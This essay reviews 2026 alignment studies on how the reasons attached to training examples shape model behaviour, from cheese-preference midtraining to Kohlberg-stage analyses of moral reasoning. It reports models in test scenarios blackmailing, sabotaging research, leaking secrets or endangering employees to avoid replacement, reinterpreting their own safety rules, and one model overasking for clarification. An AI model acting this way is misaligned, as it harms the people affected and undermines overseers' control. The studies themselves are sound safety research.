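*RewardExplainer* (2026) asks a model for a different kind of reason. The model must explain why a reward model prefers one answer, "not which response is actually better". The explanation may cite a real improvement, such as better reasoning, or a shortcut, such as unnecessary length or a confident tone. It must also name a feature that a small edit could add or remove, so that researchers can test it. If a reward model seems to favour an answer for its confidence, a researcher can remove the confident phrases and see whether the score drops. Reasons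 like these are more useful for finding out what a model has learned from a set of verdicts, because they allow for the possibility that it has learned the wrong thing.

### The same verdicts with different reasons

The clearest evidence that a reason can change what a model learns from verdicts comes from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took two copies of a language model that had been trained on a large amount of text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. They trained each copy on documents discussing a different specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave and why. Both specifications contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.

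Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, just as Dana's verdict on Tom is consistent with several principles. The earlier documents determined which value each copy learned.

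The researchers call the method midtraining because it comes between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. They also tested it in a more serious scenario, in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Midtraining on it, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

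Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The advantage of combining them shrank as the researchers added fine-tuning data. With enough conversations that included reasoning, one model reached almost zero harmful actions without any midtraining. The explanations may therefore mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, though the test had become too easy by then to tell.

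Li and colleagues also compared adding explanations with adding rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful actions. The biggest difference was in what they call policy misuse. This is when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm, much as Dana found a principle to excuse her missed deadline. In one model, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

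When the authors posted *Model Spec Midtraining* to a forum, a reader commented that a model that knows it is in training might display the values it has read about without holding them. The authors replied that they normally train the model on the documents before it learns that it is an assistant with a name. The email tests were an exception, because they started with finished assistants. The authors also accept that a capable model might later work out what the documents were for.

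### Right actions with and without deliberation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar work on Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time, on average, across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then generated thousands of scenarios like these and trained the model on responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation.

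This barely worked at first. In a second version, they gave the model that wrote the responses an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of responses, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the temptation.

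| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these scenarios | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, right action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, right action with ethical deliberation | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

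In the advice data, a user wants to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma of its own and has no tools to misuse. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader assessment of bad behaviour, so it had apparently learned something more general than how to pass three tests.

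The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. To produce it, Claude drafted a response, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and rewrote the response to fit. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no advice data.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions also told the model to be transparent, follow rules and defer to people, and the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as its justification. The results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. A cleaner test would keep the action and the tone fixed and swap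 good reasons for equally thoughtful but irrelevant ones.

The reasons in this data were also written for the reader, as the researchers had switched off the private reasoning that some models do before they answer. The training therefore taught Claude to justify good conduct to others, and its conduct then improved. Cushman's account of rationalisation describes a similar process in people, who may invent a reason to explain their behaviour and then start to act on it.

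### Mixed results elsewhere

Training a model on explanations doesn't always carry over to its behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported training one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, including why they had avoided the alternative. A second model was trained on documents about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

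On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as we would expect. But in chat, the model that had read about good choices and the one that had read about bad choices usually did about equally well, and in one test of concern for human well-being the latter did better. On tasks where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that reading about ethical failures of any kind might make them more salient to a model, which could then learn good behaviour faster.

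This may be partly because OpenAI left out examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only in combination with such examples. But Kutasov and colleagues cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed only by ordinary chat training. The studies differed in their documents, models and later training, and nobody has established which difference matters.

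Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the details of the documents matter a lot. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts before midtraining improved Gemini 3 Flash on most of its safety tests. The documents that worked specified which trait an example was meant to show, how it appeared in Gemini's behaviour, and why the behaviour showed it. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably act on them. In another attempt, the team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the model learned the behaviour without learning when it was appropriate, and began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

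Like training on written explanations, reinforcement learning can produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them.

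It is also hard to predict from a value's description what else a model will learn from it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained a separate model on each of 49 of them, and measured how each model's support for the other values changed. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one would change support for the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers instead compared the patterns of activity inside a model as it applied each value. They trained on behaviour rather than explanations, so a good explanation might make the effects more predictable. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a model will generalise well from a specification because it seems sensible to them.

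### What happens when the reason is wrong

If the reason given for a preference can influence what a model learns, a wrong reason can teach it the wrong thing. In the cheese experiment, for example, a developer might want a model to value affordable things but explain the cheese preferences by patriotism. The model's preferences about cheese would look perfect, but it would have political opinions that nobody intended.

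Suppose a company wants an honest assistant and trains it on a hundred of Dana's verdicts against employees who lied to managers, along with a reason for them. If the reason is that people who work together need to be able to trust each other's word, the assistant should also refuse to help a manager mislead the staff about layoffs. An assistant trained on the reason that employees owe their managers the truth might help the manager. Both assistants would agree with all hundred verdicts, so the company would need to test them on cases where the two reasons lead to different answers.

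Just and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on bad reasons. When they shuffled the reasons so that each one accompanied the wrong pair of answers, the resulting model won less than 1% of contests against a model trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, the model won 10%. But these errors were far more obvious than the ones people usually make. Some participants in Wu's annotation experiment wrote sensible justifications for answers they hadn't picked, and a developer couldn't filter these out by looking for nonsense.

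The theory Just and colleagues offer for why reasons help doesn't rule out this kind of error. They prove that a learner can need less data to predict verdicts when it's trained on the answers and their reasons together, assuming that each reason is highly informative about the verdict and contains little irrelevant material. A post hoc reason can easily meet both conditions, because a person who behaves like Haidt's lawyer always produces a reason that supports the verdict. The reason then predicts the verdict almost perfectly, even though it played no part in producing it.

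A model can still learn something good from an unfaithful reason. Dana's remark about trust, for example, would be useful for training an honest assistant. But if the assistant is supposed to act on her behalf, the developer needs to know whether she really holds the principle. A self-serving reason can be bad for both purposes. If thousands of employees excuse misleading their managers by saying that the deadlines were impossible, a model could learn that misleading a manager is usually justified.

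### Reasons as rules

A language model absorbs reasons along with everything else in its training data. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, designed an agent that stores each reason as a separate rule. In a simulated world, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge that people also cross. It may knock people into the water by bumping into them, and others may fall in by themselves and drown unless it pulls them out.

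The agent starts without any moral rules and learns them from a moral judge. When it does something the judge considers wrong, the judge returns two things:

$$\text{MoralJudge}(s, l(s), a) = (\varphi, X)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *l*(*s*) is the list of morally relevant facts in it, and *a* is what the agent did. φ is the obligation the agent violated, and *X* is the fact that gave rise to that obligation. For example, if the agent carries on with its delivery while somebody is drowning, *X* is "there is a person in the water" and φ is "rescue them". The agent adds the rule "if *X*, then φ" to its collection and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time.

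At every step, the agent checks which of its rules apply and whether it can satisfy them all. If two conflict, it follows the higher-ranked one, or picks at random if it hasn't learned a ranking. When a rule sets a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes control. If the rule instead sets a limit, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, the agent chooses only among actions that obey it.

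This agent's reasons are faithful by design. If it says it left its route because someone was in the water, that fact did trigger the rule that took control. A new rule also applies wherever the same fact holds, so the judge doesn't have to correct the agent at every bridge.

But the agent treats everything the judge tells it as true. In the experiments, the judge was a program with a fixed set of rules, so its verdicts were consistent and unaffected by grudges, and its stated reasons were the rules it had actually applied. If Dana were the judge, the agent would add her stated reason as a rule after hearing it once, in effect assuming that she always gives her real reasons. If she ranked two rules one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, the published algorithm would record both rankings, because it has no step for withdrawing one.

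The judge in the main experiments taught the agent to prioritize rescuing people over not pushing them. An agent with this ranking might knock one person into dangerous water to reach another. Dargasz says this is arguably sound moral reasoning, but many people would disagree because they judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it. The design makes it easy to see which rule the agent followed, but the quality of the rule still depends on the judge.

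### Whether models act on the reasons they give

Language models don't have a separate list of rules to inspect, so the reasons they give may be unrelated to what they do. Machidon and colleagues found that models can match people's verdicts while giving different reasons. Two other studies compared the moral reasons models give with the choices they make.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six well-known moral dilemmas, including the case of Heinz and the drug. They asked the models to answer in three ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted more than 600 responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages are about avoiding punishment and getting what one wants, the middle ones about social expectations and rules,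 and the highest about abstract principles such as universal rights.

The models' reasons fell into the two highest stages 86% of the time. Kasat and colleagues put the figure for people at about 20%, with roughly half of people's reasons at stage four, which concerns following rules. The models' average stage hardly changed across dilemmas or with how the researchers asked. The researchers suspect that models have learned to sound principled because the people who rate their answers reward it. If so, a model's appeal to human dignity is a stock answer, like "it hurts people" in the calculation about Dana, and is weak evidence of what produced its choice.

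Overall, though, the models' reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Only some models showed what Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling, where they gave high-principled reasons but chose actions that seemed to fit a lower stage. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained to reason. Even this evidence is shaky, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights, so the refusal alone doesn't show which stage applies.

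*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared models' stated values with their advice, using 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. A model first indicated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. It then wrote a reply, once directly and once after reasoning through four steps. Another model labelled which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

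The score below measures how well the replies matched the stated values, where 1 is a perfect match. All four models answered the same 500 situations:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini-3-Flash | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Reply after reasoning | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

When models reasoned before replying, the match got slightly worse in three of them and slightly better in Gemini-3-Flash. Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as power, achievement and excitement that were then missing from its reply. Security and concern for everyone's welfare were more likely to carry over. When the researchers tried correcting the models, rewriting the final reply worked better than repairing the reasoning that led to it.

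The low scores probably exaggerate the inconsistency. If a model says advice should encourage tradition and then writes a good reply that doesn't mention tradition, the method counts this as a mismatch. The labelling model's labels also matched those of human readers only moderately well. But these problems affect both kinds of reply, so they don't obviously explain why reasoning failed to help. Except for Gemini-3-Flash, the models are fairly old or small, and the researchers imposed the four steps through the prompt, so models trained to reason may behave differently.

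In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to imagine equally accurate AI systems that differed in how they reasoned. About 87% could think of situations in which they would prefer a system that reasons like a thoughtful person and reports its reasoning accurately, and a majority preferred such a system for advice on moral dilemmas. The researchers also warn that when a model trained on written principles cites one of them, nobody can reliably verify that the principle influenced its decision.

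The cheese experiment offers a partial answer. Li and colleagues changed only the reasons in the documents, and the models' later choices changed too, so the reasons a model reads in training can affect what it does. But this doesn't tell us whether the reason a model gives for a particular decision is faithful. To find out, researchers can do what they would do with Dana and change the fact that the reason mentions. If a model refuses to help Tom lie because his manager will plan around the report, it should be less reluctant once it is told that the manager has cancelled the project. A model is easier to test than a person, because researchers can show it hundreds of versions of the case, each in a new conversation, so that its earlier answers don't influence later ones.
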